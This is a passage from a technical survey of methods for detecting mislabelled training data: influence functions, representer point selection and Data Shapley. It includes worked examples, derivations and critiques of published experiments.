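If u stops changing, Hu = v, as required. But the recursion converges only if all eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and 2. The four-point Hessian of 5 is too large, but multiplying it by 0.1 gives uⱼ = v + 0.5uⱼ₋₁, which converges. With v = 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Multiplying the limit by the same 0.1 gives 0.2, which is 1/5.

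LiSSA saves time by replacing H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen example or a small batch. The resulting estimate is noisy, but averaging several runs reduces the noise. On MNIST, ten runs of 5,000 steps with one example per step gave accurate estimates, using 50,000 draws in total, fewer than the 55,000 training images. Even a single run identified the most influential examples.

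Klochkov and Liu show that the recursion is stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic function that conjugate gradients minimises. The scaling factor acts as the learning rate and must be small enough for the largest eigenvalue. If each batch has too few examples, the estimate can fail to converge even though it is right on average. For ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, they recommend a scaling factor of 0.003, at least 100 images per batch and at least 150 steps, assuming a damping of 5. Damping raises the smallest eigenvalues, which speeds up convergence.

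Stopping the recursion too early leaves its estimate too small in low-curvature directions, where it converges more slowly. For example, in a direction with a scaled eigenvalue of 0.001, 1,000 steps recover only about 63% of the correct value. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls this effect implicit damping and finds that low-curvature directions are essential for good influence estimates.

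The two scores for wrong labels differ greatly in how many solves they require. Influence on validation loss needs only one solve for the whole validation set and all training examples. One averages the gradients of all validation examples into a single vector, ∇L(validation), and solves for s = H⁻¹∇L(validation). The score of each training example z is then the dot product −s · ∇L(z, θ̂).

Self-influence has no such shortcut, because each training example's own gradient must be multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Exact scores for 4,147 emails require 4,147 solves, unless the model is small enough that the Hessian can be inverted or factorised once and the result reused. For larger networks, one can approximate the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. A diagonal approximation keeps only one curvature value per parameter. EK-FAC, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe, handles each layer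 separately and builds that layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices.

### The spam experiment

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on Enron1, a set of legitimate and spam emails, using 4,147 for training and 1,035 for testing. They represented each email by the words it contains, flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training emails (about 415), and trained a logistic regression. They then simulated inspecting the emails in ranked order and correcting each flipped label they found. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

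Checking in order of self-influence found flipped labels faster than checking in order of training loss, and both did better than a random order. Test accuracy also recovered fastest with self-influence. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no recovery rates in the text. Results varied so little between repeats that the error bars on the curves are invisible.

The comparison was fair, since both scores came from the same model and neither used clean labels. The model was an ordinary logistic regression with a convex objective, which is the setting where the theory works best. The factorisation above implies that the advantage over training loss must come almost entirely from the leverage term. But the experiment covered only one two-class dataset, one noise rate and uniformly random label flips.

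Later experiments on MNIST used neural networks. *f-INE* repeated the design with 20% wrong labels. Influence functions trailed TracIn at recovering flipped labels by just under 4% on average. Zhu and Cangelosi also ranked the original MNIST training images, without adding any errors, and judged 16 of the 20 images with the highest self-influence to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Several "3"s looked more like malformed "8"s. Zhu and Cangelosi did not report how many such images a ranking by training loss would have found.

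Self-influence loses its advantage when a network has memorised its wrong labels, because the gradients on those examples shrink along with the losses. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after memorisation, self-influence without the Hessian had an AUROC of 0.75 on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, compared with 0.76 for training loss.

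### Replacing the Hessian with the identity

The Hessian causes most of the difficulty, and Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) remove it in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* by replacing its inverse with the identity matrix. Influence on validation loss then becomes the dot product of two gradients, and self-influence becomes the squared length of one gradient. In the four-point example, the ranking stays the same because with one parameter the Hessian only divides every score by 5. In logistic regression, self-influence becomes (1 − p)² times the squared length of the input, so leverage no longer depends on how common that kind of input is.

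Yang and colleagues compared two versions of influence on validation loss, with and without the Hessian, using synthetic points in two dimensions. For a logistic regression with 150 training points, 10 of them with flipped labels, the two versions' scores were almost perfectly correlated and ranked the points in the same order. They then trained a small neural network on 200 points in two interlocking half-moons, with 20 labels flipped. The version with the Hessian mixed flipped and correct points, while the version without it separated them clearly. They suggest that errors in approximating the inverse Hessian caused the mixing.

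The close agreement in logistic regression does not extend to all data. Koh and Liang had already removed the Hessian from the influence calculation for a logistic regression that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image therefore appeared helpful and every other image harmful. Many images with the same label were harmful when the calculation included the Hessian.

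Yang and colleagues also used five datasets with real human errors: three versions of CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N (100 classes) and Animal-10N (animal photographs). They trained a network, removed the 5% of examples that each score rated worst and retrained five times. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over all five datasets for ResNet-34 and over three of them for the other two networks. The versions with the Hessian use LiSSA.

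| Network | No removal | Validation influence, Hessian | Validation influence, identity | Self-influence, Hessian | Self-influence, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 80.90 | 82.05 | 82.27 | 82.22 | 82.45 |
| ViT | 68.87 | 69.07 | 69.28 | 69.66 | 69.36 |
| MLP-Mixer | 60.91 | 61.58 | 61.55 | 61.34 | 62.14 |

The identity matrix did better in four of the six comparisons, mostly by amounts similar to the variation between retraining runs. This is good evidence that dropping the Hessian does little harm on such data, though it only weakly supports a benefit. A variant that averages the scores from five randomly perturbed copies of the network reached 82.93% with ResNet-34, the highest average for that network.

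The experiment measures accuracy after deletion, not how many wrong labels each method found. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, 40% of the labels are wrong, so deleting 5% of the data could remove at most an eighth of them. The comparison also lacks training loss and random deletion as baselines. Yang and colleagues warn that the simplified score can fail on an undertrained model, whose gradients are still unstable.

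*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) argues for more accurate curvature estimates. The two positions are compatible if their aims differ. Predicting the size of the change after retraining requires a good Hessian, but wrong labels can be found as long as they rank near the top of the list.

### Errors concentrated in one class

*Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) studies wrong labels that affect only one class, as might happen if annotators consistently overlooked a disease. The first experiment used the 11,791 MNIST training images of 4s and 9s. Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s, about 1,190 images, and trained a three-layer convolutional network. They approximated the Hessian by its diagonal and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network misclassified.

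At a score threshold of 0.5, the method flagged almost 90% of the images with flipped labels and 0.40% of the others. About 96% of the roughly 1,110 flagged images had flipped labels. A reviewer would find nearly 90% of the flipped labels by inspecting about 9% of the training set.

This result depends on favourable conditions. The flips all went in one direction, so they should push the network towards classifying 9s as 4s. The score is then used to find the training images that contributed to the network's mistakes, and identifying those mistakes requires correct labels for the test images. Someone who did not know which labels were flipped would have had no obvious reason to choose 0.5 as the threshold. The study does not report training loss for comparison, and a high loss might have revealed many of the same images.

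The second experiment used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) to negative. They trained a ResNet-18 and computed the Hessian for its last layer only. Images with changed labels again tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled images also scored high.

For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. Jørgensen and colleagues think this is more than chance. If flips made up a tenth of the training set, as they would with equal numbers of positive and negative images, ten images chosen at random would include at least three flipped ones about 7% of the time, so this case is weak evidence. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer Hessian or a poorly trained network may explain the weaker separation. The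 images, the network and the Hessian approximation all differed from the MNIST experiment, so we cannot tell from the results which difference was responsible.

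## Representer point selection: reading an example's weight in the final layer

Representer point selection is much faster than influence functions because it needs no Hessian. Yeh and colleagues derive a sum for a network's final layer with one term per training example, and the method scores each example by its term. That term depends partly on how badly the model fits the recorded label, so it can help find wrong labels.

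### The decomposition

Let fᵢ be the feature vector that the earlier layers compute from an input xᵢ, and let W be the weight matrix of a linear final layer. Their product, Φ(xᵢ) = Wfᵢ, contains one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities.

Suppose the training objective is the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖², where λ is positive and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. At a stationary point the gradient of the objective is zero, so

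(1/n) Σ ∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂W + 2λW = 0.

The matrix W affects the loss on example i only through the scores Wfᵢ. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂W is therefore ∂L/∂Φ(xᵢ) times fᵢᵀ. Solving for W gives

W = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L(xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂Φ(xᵢ).

Multiplying both sides by the feature vector fₜ of a test example gives the representer theorem of Yeh and colleagues:

Φ(xₜ) = Σ αᵢ (fᵢᵀfₜ).

Here αᵢ is the training example's weight, which has one entry per class. The dot product fᵢᵀfₜ is the feature similarity between the training and test examples. Their product, αᵢfᵢᵀfₜ, is the representer value, so a training example has a large representer value only if its weight is large and its features resemble those of the test example. A positive entry in the representer value raises the test example's score for that class, and a negative entry lowers it.

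The proof uses only the gradient with respect to W, so the stationary point need not be a minimum, the objective need not be convex, and the earlier layers can have any form. But the decomposition takes the features as given, so a training example's weight does not include any effect the example had on the earlier layers. If the final layer has an unpenalized constant term, that term must be added to the sum separately.

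The theorem also depends on the squared penalty, because its gradient, 2λW, lets us solve for W. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models* derives similar decompositions for other penalties, including the ℓ1 penalty (the sum of the absolute values of the parameters), which sets many parameters to zero.

Training must get very close to the stationary point. If a gradient g remains when training stops, the sum differs from W by g/(2λ), so a small λ magnifies the error. With λ = 0.001, a remaining gradient of 0.001 in one entry makes the sum wrong by 0.5 in that entry. Yeh and colleagues therefore train the network in the usual way and then fine-tune it with a more precise optimiser. Fine-tuning only the final layer is enough.

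### Ranking by the weight for the recorded class

To look for wrong labels, Yeh and colleagues train a model on the recorded labels with the squared penalty. They compute αᵢ for every training example, take the entry for the recorded class, and sort the examples by the absolute value of that entry, largest first.

For a classifier with softmax and cross-entropy loss, this ranking turns out to be a familiar one. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded class, so that the loss is −log p. The derivative of the loss is p − 1 with respect to the score for the recorded class and pₖ with respect to the score for any other class k. Substituting these into the formula for α gives

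α for the recorded class = (1 − p)/(2λn),

α for another class k = −pₖ/(2λn).

Since λ and n are the same for every example, the ranking depends only on p. Both 1 − p and −log p fall as p rises, so ranking by α gives the same order as ranking by training loss at the same fitted model. This equivalence follows from the formula, though Yeh and colleagues do not report it. If both use the same model, their score therefore cannot find more wrong labels than training loss, the baseline that needs the least computation.

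In the earlier comparison of self-influence and training loss, email A had p = 0.1 and email B had p = 0.4. Their weights are 0.9/(2λn) and 0.6/(2λn), so A ranks first, as it does by loss. Self-influence ranked B first because of B's leverage.

Ranking examples by the size of α does not always give the same order as ranking them by training loss. Under the hinge loss, the derivative has the same size for every example inside the margin, so α is the same size for a slightly bad fit and a very bad one, even though their losses differ. With squared loss, the size of α is proportional to the error, so the two orders match again.

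In the four-point example, λ = 1.25 and n = 4, so 2λn = 10 and each weight is (y − θx)/10. The feature is the input itself, so multiplying a point's weight by its input gives that point's term in θ.

| Input | Recorded label | Training loss | Weight α | Term in θ | Size of α × input² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.405 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
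| 2 | −1 | 0.72 | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0.48 |

The four terms add up to 0.1, the fitted θ. The flipped point has the largest weight, and its term is the only one that reduces the slope. With a single output, the sign of α follows the recorded label, so the ranking has to use the absolute value.

The last column shows the size of each point's representer value for itself, which is the size of its weight α multiplied by its feature similarity to itself. The correctly labelled point at −2 moves from last place when ranked by α to second place when ranked by this value, as it did with self-influence, because its input is far from zero.

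If training stops before reaching a stationary point, the decomposition no longer holds exactly, but the ranking may stay the same. For example, stopping at θ = 0.2 gives weights of −0.06, −0.08, 0.08 and −0.14. The terms then add up to 0 instead of 0.2, but the weights still have the same order by size. Similarly, with cross-entropy, 1 − p and the loss rank examples in the same order whether or not training has finished.

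According to its documentation, one library, DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, uses the entry of α for the predicted class instead of the recorded class. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat" and the model assigns probabilities of 0.1 to cat, 0.7 to dog and 0.2 to frog. In units of 1/(2λn), the example's weight is 0.9 for cat, the recorded class, and −0.7 for dog, the predicted class. Sorting the predicted-class weights from high to low without taking absolute values would put this suspicious example near the bottom.

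One conference reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues doubted that representer values could indicate wrong labels, since large positive values tended to belong to similar images with correct labels. The objection is reasonable for representer values computed for a test image, because these depend on feature similarity. An example's weight for its recorded class does not include that similarity and measures only how badly the model fits the label, so it provides the same indirect evidence of a wrong label as a high training loss.

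### Weights for a model that is already trained

If an existing model was trained without a penalty on the final layer, retraining it with the penalty could change its behaviour. Yeh and colleagues instead fit a substitute that has the penalty and imitates the existing model's outputs. In practice, they start from the existing parameters and adjust only the final layer. A smaller λ allows a closer imitation but can take longer to converge. For the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with λ = 0.001, the class probabilities computed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones, on both training and test images.

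But this version fits the model's outputs instead of the recorded labels, which changes what α measures. Let q be the existing model's probability for a class and p the substitute's. The same derivation as before gives

α for that class = (q − p)/(2λn).

This formula does not use the recorded label. Suppose the existing model gives a mislabelled photograph's recorded class a probability of q = 0.10, and the substitute gives it p = 0.12. The weight is then only −0.02, in units of 1/(2λn). Fitting the labels instead would give 0.88 at the same p. A correctly labelled photograph with q = 0.95 and p = 0.90 has a weight of 0.05, so it would rank above the mislabelled one.

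The four-point example shows the loss of information more clearly. Fitting a substitute model with the same penalty to the outputs of the model with θ = 0.1 gives θ = 0.05. The weights are −0.01, −0.005, 0.005 and 0.01. The flipped point at 2 now has the same absolute weight as the correctly labelled point at −2, so ranking by absolute weight cannot separate them.

Some information about the labels can still reach α through the existing model. A network that has memorised a wrong label gives it a probability close to 1. Depending on the network and λ, the penalty may prevent the substitute from matching this probability, which leaves a large difference between q and p. Anyone who uses representer points to find wrong labels should therefore check which version a program computes, especially as one later comparison found that they recovered about as many as random inspection.

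Yeh and colleagues applied this version to Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs. Their network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most reduced the antelope score. All four showed antelopes but were labelled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. Some of the images showed both animals, so the labels were not necessarily wrong, but training on them led the network to ignore the antelopes.

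The repeated appearance of the four images is weaker evidence than it seems. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found that the method ranks training examples almost identically for all test images with the same predicted class. The four images might therefore have ranked high for other test images that the network classified as deer. Yeh and colleagues do not report how the four images ranked for correctly classified antelopes, which would show whether their high ranking was specific to the mistakes.

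### The automobile and horse test

Yeh and colleagues tested their ranking on the automobile and horse images in CIFAR-10. They flipped 40% of the labels and trained a logistic regression, whose test accuracy was only 0.55. They then corrected flipped labels in ranked order and retrained the model. All methods used the same penalty (λ = 0.01), and the results are averages over five random splits.

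Inspecting examples in order of |α| recovered as many flipped labels as ordering them by influence function, and both recovered more than a random order. After retraining, the representer ranking gave the highest test accuracy. The paper shows these results as curves and does not give recovery rates in the text.

The text mentions four rankings but describes only representer weights, influence functions and random order. The fourth was probably training loss. A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper described an earlier version of the test, on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, that compared representer values with influence functions, a loss-based ranking and random order. If the published test included training loss from the same fitted model, the loss curve should be identical to the representer curve, and any difference would have to come from different models or a different calculation.

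The earlier version may have used a different score. Another reviewer said it ranked examples by the size of each example's representer value for itself, which includes the length of the feature vector. The published version uses |α| alone, so even if the earlier score beat training loss in that version's test, the result would not apply to the published score.

Pruthi and colleagues describe this test and Koh and Liang's spam experiment as measurements of self-influence. The representer weight differs slightly from self-influence because it lacks the leverage term that put self-influence ahead of training loss on the spam data. If Yeh and colleagues also used self-influence for their influence ranking, the equal recovery here suggests that leverage gave no advantage on these images.

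The higher accuracy after retraining is hard to interpret because, with equal recovery, the two rankings corrected equally many labels, though not necessarily the same ones. In the earlier MNIST test, a reviewer noticed that randomly inspecting 15% of the data found fewer flipped labels than following the loss or influence ranking, yet led to higher accuracy after retraining. For a reviewer who wants to find wrong labels, the recovery curves therefore matter more than the accuracy curves.

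The flip rate of 40% was also far above the rate of wrong labels in most datasets, and a model with an accuracy of 0.55 hardly distinguishes the two classes. Suppose it predicted the true class for 55% of the training images, whether or not their labels were flipped. About 45% of the images where its prediction disagreed with the recorded label would then have flipped labels, compared with 40% of images picked at random. The most confident disagreements could be more informative, but a model this weak is a poor test of any ranking that relies on its predictions.

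### A version without the penalty

Sui and colleagues wanted to explain the original network, without first adding a penalty to its final layer. They found that the training images that best explained a prediction changed with the strength of the penalty. Their version instead relies on the gradient of the average loss being close to zero in a well-trained network.

Let W be the trained final layer and W* a nearby matrix, which they obtain by taking one small step that increases the loss. A first-order expansion of the gradient around W* gives

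W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹∇L(xᵢ, W*),

where H is the Hessian for the final layer. This is a Newton step from W* back to W. Each example's term in the sum is (1/n)(W* − H⁻¹∇L(xᵢ, W*)), and multiplying that term by fₜ gives its contribution to a test prediction. Like influence functions, the formula assumes a strictly convex loss, or damping, and a network trained close to convergence.

Without its penalty, the four-point model has θ = 0.2 and a Hessian of 2.5. With W* very close to 0.2, the terms are 0.17, 0.13, 0.13 and −0.23, which add up to 0.2. Multiplying each term by its point's input gives that point's contribution to its own prediction, and the sizes of these contributions are 0.34, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.46. The flipped point ranks first and the point at −2 second, the same order as self-influence, because the formula again contains the gradient and the inverse Hessian.

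Sui and colleagues rank examples by the size of each one's contribution to its own prediction to find wrong labels. They flipped between 20% and 30% of the labels in three datasets: horse and car images from CIFAR-10, IMDB film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and German credit records labelled by risk. After inspecting 40% of the CIFAR-10 data, their version had found about 60 more flipped labels than the original method, a lead of 3 percentage points. On the film reviews, the lead was about 35 labels, or 1 percentage point. Their version also did slightly better than influence functions on all three datasets.

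These leads are small, and every method missed many flipped labels. After a reviewer had inspected 40% of the data, the best ranking had found less than 70% of the flipped labels on both the images and the film reviews, while random inspection would find 40%. The networks may have memorised many of the flipped labels, which would make them hard to find with any score based on the final model.

The comparison does not include training loss, though the original method may approximate it. Sui and colleagues write its α as a derivative of the loss on the recorded label, evaluated after fine-tuning the final layer. If they computed it that way, |α| ranks examples in the same order as the fine-tuned model's training loss. They also state that, for the original method, ranking by |α| is equivalent to ranking by each example's contribution to its own prediction. This is true when all feature vectors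 have similar lengths, but the four-point example shows that it can fail when the lengths differ.

On the credit records, Sui and colleagues compared their version only with influence functions and random order. The model was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. The original method cannot fine-tune such a model with a squared penalty, though a later adaptation called TREX handles trees.

### Choosing other weights and similarities

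Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, set out five conditions for a score that measures a training example's effect on a test prediction. One is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. Another is that if one example has no effect on a second, the second should have none on the first, provided both affect their own predictions. They prove that a score meets all five conditions exactly when it is a weight for the training example times a kernel, a measure of similarity between the training and test inputs that behaves like a dot product of their features.

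Representer point selection multiplies a training example's weight by its similarity to the test example, computed from final-layer features. Influence functions also have this form, but their similarity uses gradients and the inverse Hessian. One can therefore change the weight and the similarity separately.

Tsai and colleagues compare three kinds of weight. The surrogate derivative comes from a substitute fitted to the model's outputs, as in the version for trained models, so it does not use the recorded label. The target derivative uses the trained model's loss on the recorded label. For softmax and cross-entropy, its entry for the recorded class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's predicted probability for that class, so ranking examples by this entry gives the same order as ranking them by training loss. The tracking weight is the sum of the loss derivatives from each training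 step that used the example, each multiplied by the learning rate.

To compare the weights, Tsai and colleagues picked a test example and removed the training examples that most reduced its score, up to 10% of the training set. They retrained the network and measured how much the score rose. The table shows average rises for small networks trained on two classes at a time. Every case used the same similarity, computed with gradients from all layers.

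| Weight | Uses the recorded label | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate derivative | Only through the trained model | 1.88 | 2.27 |
| Target derivative | Yes | 2.41 | 2.81 |
| Tracking | Yes, throughout training | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Random removal | No | −0.50 | 0.14 |

Tracking weights also did better than the original representer points when the similarity used only the final layer. The average rise went from 2.51 to 3.44 on MNIST, from 1.65 to 2.26 on CIFAR-10, from 0.37 to 1.34 on a set of toxic comments, and from 0.86 to 2.14 on news articles. Tsai and colleagues suggest that derivatives become less informative once training has converged and the loss has flattened.

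That explanation is a reason to try using tracking weights to find wrong labels. A network may fit most correct labels early in training and memorise the wrong ones later. By the end, p is close to 1 for both, but the memorised examples have accumulated larger values of 1 − p during training. But Tsai and colleagues did not plant wrong labels or report recovery rates. Their test measures which examples lower a particular prediction, and a correctly labelled example from another class can also do that.

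## Data Shapley: averaging an example's contribution over many training sets

Influence functions and representer points describe a single fitted model, whereas Data Shapley depends on how the model performs when trained on many different subsets of the data. The examples with the lowest Shapley values are the most suspicious.

### The formula and its fairness conditions

Let D be a training set of n examples. The utility V(S) is the performance of the model that the learning algorithm produces from a subset S, and V(∅) is the performance with no data, such as that of random guessing. The Data Shapley value of example i is

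φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. Dividing by this number averages the changes within each size, and the factor 1/n then averages over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1. Every size therefore has the same total weight. With 1,000 examples, the single empty subset counts as much as all the subsets of 500 together.

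The same value results from adding the examples to the training set one at a time in a random order. The value of example i is the change in utility when it joins, averaged over all orders. Example i is equally likely to take any position in the order, so every subset size again gets the same weight.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, restate them for data. In slightly simplified form they are:

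- Null player: an example that never changes the utility has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset have the same value.
- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of two utilities, an example's value is the sum of its values under each.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain from the data, V(D) − V(∅).

The first three conditions alone do not determine the formula up to a constant factor, although Ghorbani and Zou, who list only these three, state that they do. The leave-one-out value also meets all three. Kwon and Zou (2021) show in *Beta Shapley* that these conditions leave the weights of the subset sizes open. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size. Adding efficiency forces the weights to be equal.

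These conditions suit dividing a payment. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) consider a market where patients upload medical records and share what a buyer pays to train a model on them. None of the conditions concerns whether a label is correct. Efficiency does not affect the ranking, since doubling every value would violate it but leave the order unchanged, a point Kwon and Zou also make.

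A low value means that an example adds little to performance or reduces it, whether or not its label is correct. Ghorbani and Zou added random noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish without changing any labels. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of these photographs fell relative to the others. They also valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. They suspect that its patients were unusual, because age was the best predictor in the population as a whole but hardly differed between Nottingham's healthy and diagnosed patients.

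Medical images can have both kinds of problem at once. In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays. They note that large imaging datasets often contain poor labels extracted from medical reports, as well as images with artefacts from the equipment. A low value alone does not show which problem an X-ray has.

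### What the method needs

Data Shapley treats the learning algorithm as a black box, so it needs no gradients and works for decision trees or naive Bayes as well as for neural networks. But you must be able to rerun the algorithm on any subset of the training data, including very small ones, so you can't use Data Shapley if you have a trained model but not its training procedure.

Data Shapley normally measures utility on a validation set with trusted labels, so a mislabelled example that affects no prediction on that set gets a value near zero. Influence on validation loss has the same limitation. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) proposes "self-valuation", which does not require specifying an evaluation task in advance, but the methods below all use a validation set.

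### The four-point example

Let the utility be accuracy on the two validation points, (−1, −1) and (1, +1). It is 0.5 when there is no data or when θ = 0, since the model then favours neither class. The products of input and label for the four training points are 2, 1, 1 and −2, and θ has the same sign as the sum of the products for the points used in training. Accuracy is 1 if that sum is positive and 0 if it is negative.

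The flipped point at 2 can join eight subsets of the other points:

| Size of subset | Accuracy before and after the flipped point joins | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No data: 0.5 to 0 | −0.500 |
| 1 | {−2}: 1 to 0.5; {−1}: 1 to 0; {1}: 1 to 0 | −0.833 |
| 2 | {−2, −1}: 1 to 1; {−2, 1}: 1 to 1; {−1, 1}: 1 to 0.5 | −0.167 |
| 3 | {−2, −1, 1}: 1 to 1 | 0 |

The average of the last column is −0.375. The same calculation for the other points gives:

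| Input | Label | Data Shapley value | Leave-one-out value (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Correct | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| −1 | Correct | 0.208 | 0 |
| 1 | Correct | 0.208 | 0 |
| 2 | Flipped | −0.375 | 0 |

The Data Shapley values add up to 0.5, the gain in accuracy from 0.5 without data to 1 with all four points. Only the flipped point has a negative value. Leave-one-out with accuracy as the measure again misses the flipped point, because the point lowers accuracy only in smaller subsets.

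The example also shows why the validation labels matter. If one of the two labels were wrong, every subset would have an accuracy of 0.5 and all four values would be zero. If both were wrong, every value would change sign, and a reviewer would start with the correctly labelled point at −2.

### Truncated Monte Carlo sampling

A training set of 1,000 examples has more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from random orders. Their main algorithm, TMC-Shapley (truncated Monte Carlo), works as follows:

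1. Train on all the data and record the utility V(D).
2. Put the examples in a random order and start from V(∅).
3. Add the next example, retrain on all the examples added so far, and record the change in utility as that example's contribution.
4. Once the utility is within a set tolerance of V(D), stop retraining and record a contribution of zero for every remaining example in this order.
5. Update each example's average contribution, then repeat from step 2 with a new order until the averages settle.

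Step 4 truncates because one more example usually changes the score little once the training set is large. The tolerance comes from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the original with replacement and measures how much the same model's score varies. For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, so smaller differences are weak evidence about the model's true performance.

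Truncation can discard information. In the four-point example, any order that begins with a correctly labelled point reaches the full accuracy of 1 immediately. The algorithm then stops, even if the flipped point would have lowered the accuracy next. Truncation raises the flipped point's value from −0.375 to −0.125, though the point still ranks last.

Ghorbani and Zou compared their estimates with exact values for synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, and the correlations were between 0.984 and 0.995. For larger synthetic datasets, they tested only the effect of truncation. When they computed contributions for only the first quarter of each order, the rank correlation with the untruncated values was around 0.8. The two rankings agree well overall, but individual examples could still be ranked very differently.

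The number of orders matters too. For 1,000 examples with accuracy as the utility, a general bound cited by Jia and colleagues calls for about 212,000 random orders to bring every estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. Even an error of 0.01 would be large, since the values add up to less than 1 and so average less than 0.001. The bound is a worst case, and in practice people stop much earlier. According to *Chunked Data Shapley* (2025), which groups the data into chunks to save time, approximations often still take hours for a few thousand rows.

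### The one-pass gradient version

Ghorbani and Zou's second algorithm, G-Shapley, avoids retraining for models that learn by gradient descent. It starts with random parameters and measures their performance. It then takes the first example in a random order, makes one gradient step to reduce the loss on that example, and measures performance again. The change in performance is the example's contribution. The algorithm repeats this step for each remaining example, starting from the updated parameters each time. It then resets the parameters, repeats the process with new random orders, and averages each example's contributions across the orders.

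Each order therefore takes one pass through the data instead of up to n separate training runs. A normal learning rate is too small for one pass, so Ghorbani and Zou use a larger one, which they find by searching for the rate that gives the best model after that pass. The method measures contributions to this briefly trained model, which may behave differently from the final one.

How closely the two algorithms agree depends on the model. Their values correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for logistic regression on 1,000 synthetic examples, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 for a neural network. On the data with flipped labels, the correlation was only 0.57 for flower photographs and 0.62 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Yet Ghorbani and Zou report that G-Shapley found flipped labels about as well as TMC-Shapley. Evidently, both algorithms can rank most of the mislabelled examples near the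 bottom while differing a good deal on the correctly labelled ones.

### Three tests against leave-one-out

Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three datasets and computed the values on a separate set of 1,000 examples in each case.

| Data | Model | Training examples | Flipped labels | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | Naive Bayes | 3,000 | 600 | Similar to random |
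| Flower photographs, five classes | Logistic regression on features from a pretrained network | 1,000 | 100 | Reasonably good |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and tops against shirts | Small convolutional network | 1,000 | 100 | Similar to random |

Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections to find the flipped labels in all three tests. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no recovery rates in the text.

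Leave-one-out probably performs poorly partly because of the utility, as in the four-point example. Accuracy on 1,000 examples changes in steps of 0.001, and removing one of 1,000 or 3,000 training examples often changes no predictions. Many flipped and correct examples would then have the same value, zero. For the neural network, random variation between training runs adds to the problem.

Leave-one-out was therefore a weak baseline, and the tests did not compare Data Shapley with training loss or self-influence. Data Shapley also used 1,000 labels from outside the corrupted training set, as many as there were training examples in two of the three tests. Anyone with that many trusted labels could train a model on them and look for training examples whose labels disagree with its predictions. The tests do not show whether Data Shapley would find more flipped labels than this simpler method.

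### Exact values for a nearest-neighbour classifier

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts an input's class from the K training examples closest to it. Training it only requires storing the data. Jia and colleagues proved that their method, KNN-Shapley, computes the classifier's exact Data Shapley values by sorting the training examples by distance, without sampling subsets.

For a single validation example, we number the n training examples by their distance from it, nearest first. We set mᵢ to 1 if training example i has the same label as the validation example, and to 0 otherwise. The utility of a subset is the number of matching labels among its K members nearest to the validation example, divided by K, and the utility of the empty subset is zero.

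The Shapley value of neighbour i minus that of neighbour i + 1 is an average of V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S ∪ {i+1}) over subsets S of the other n − 2 examples, again with equal weight for every size. No example lies between the two in distance, so replacing i + 1 with i matters only if S contains fewer than K examples nearer than i, in which case the utility changes by (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K.

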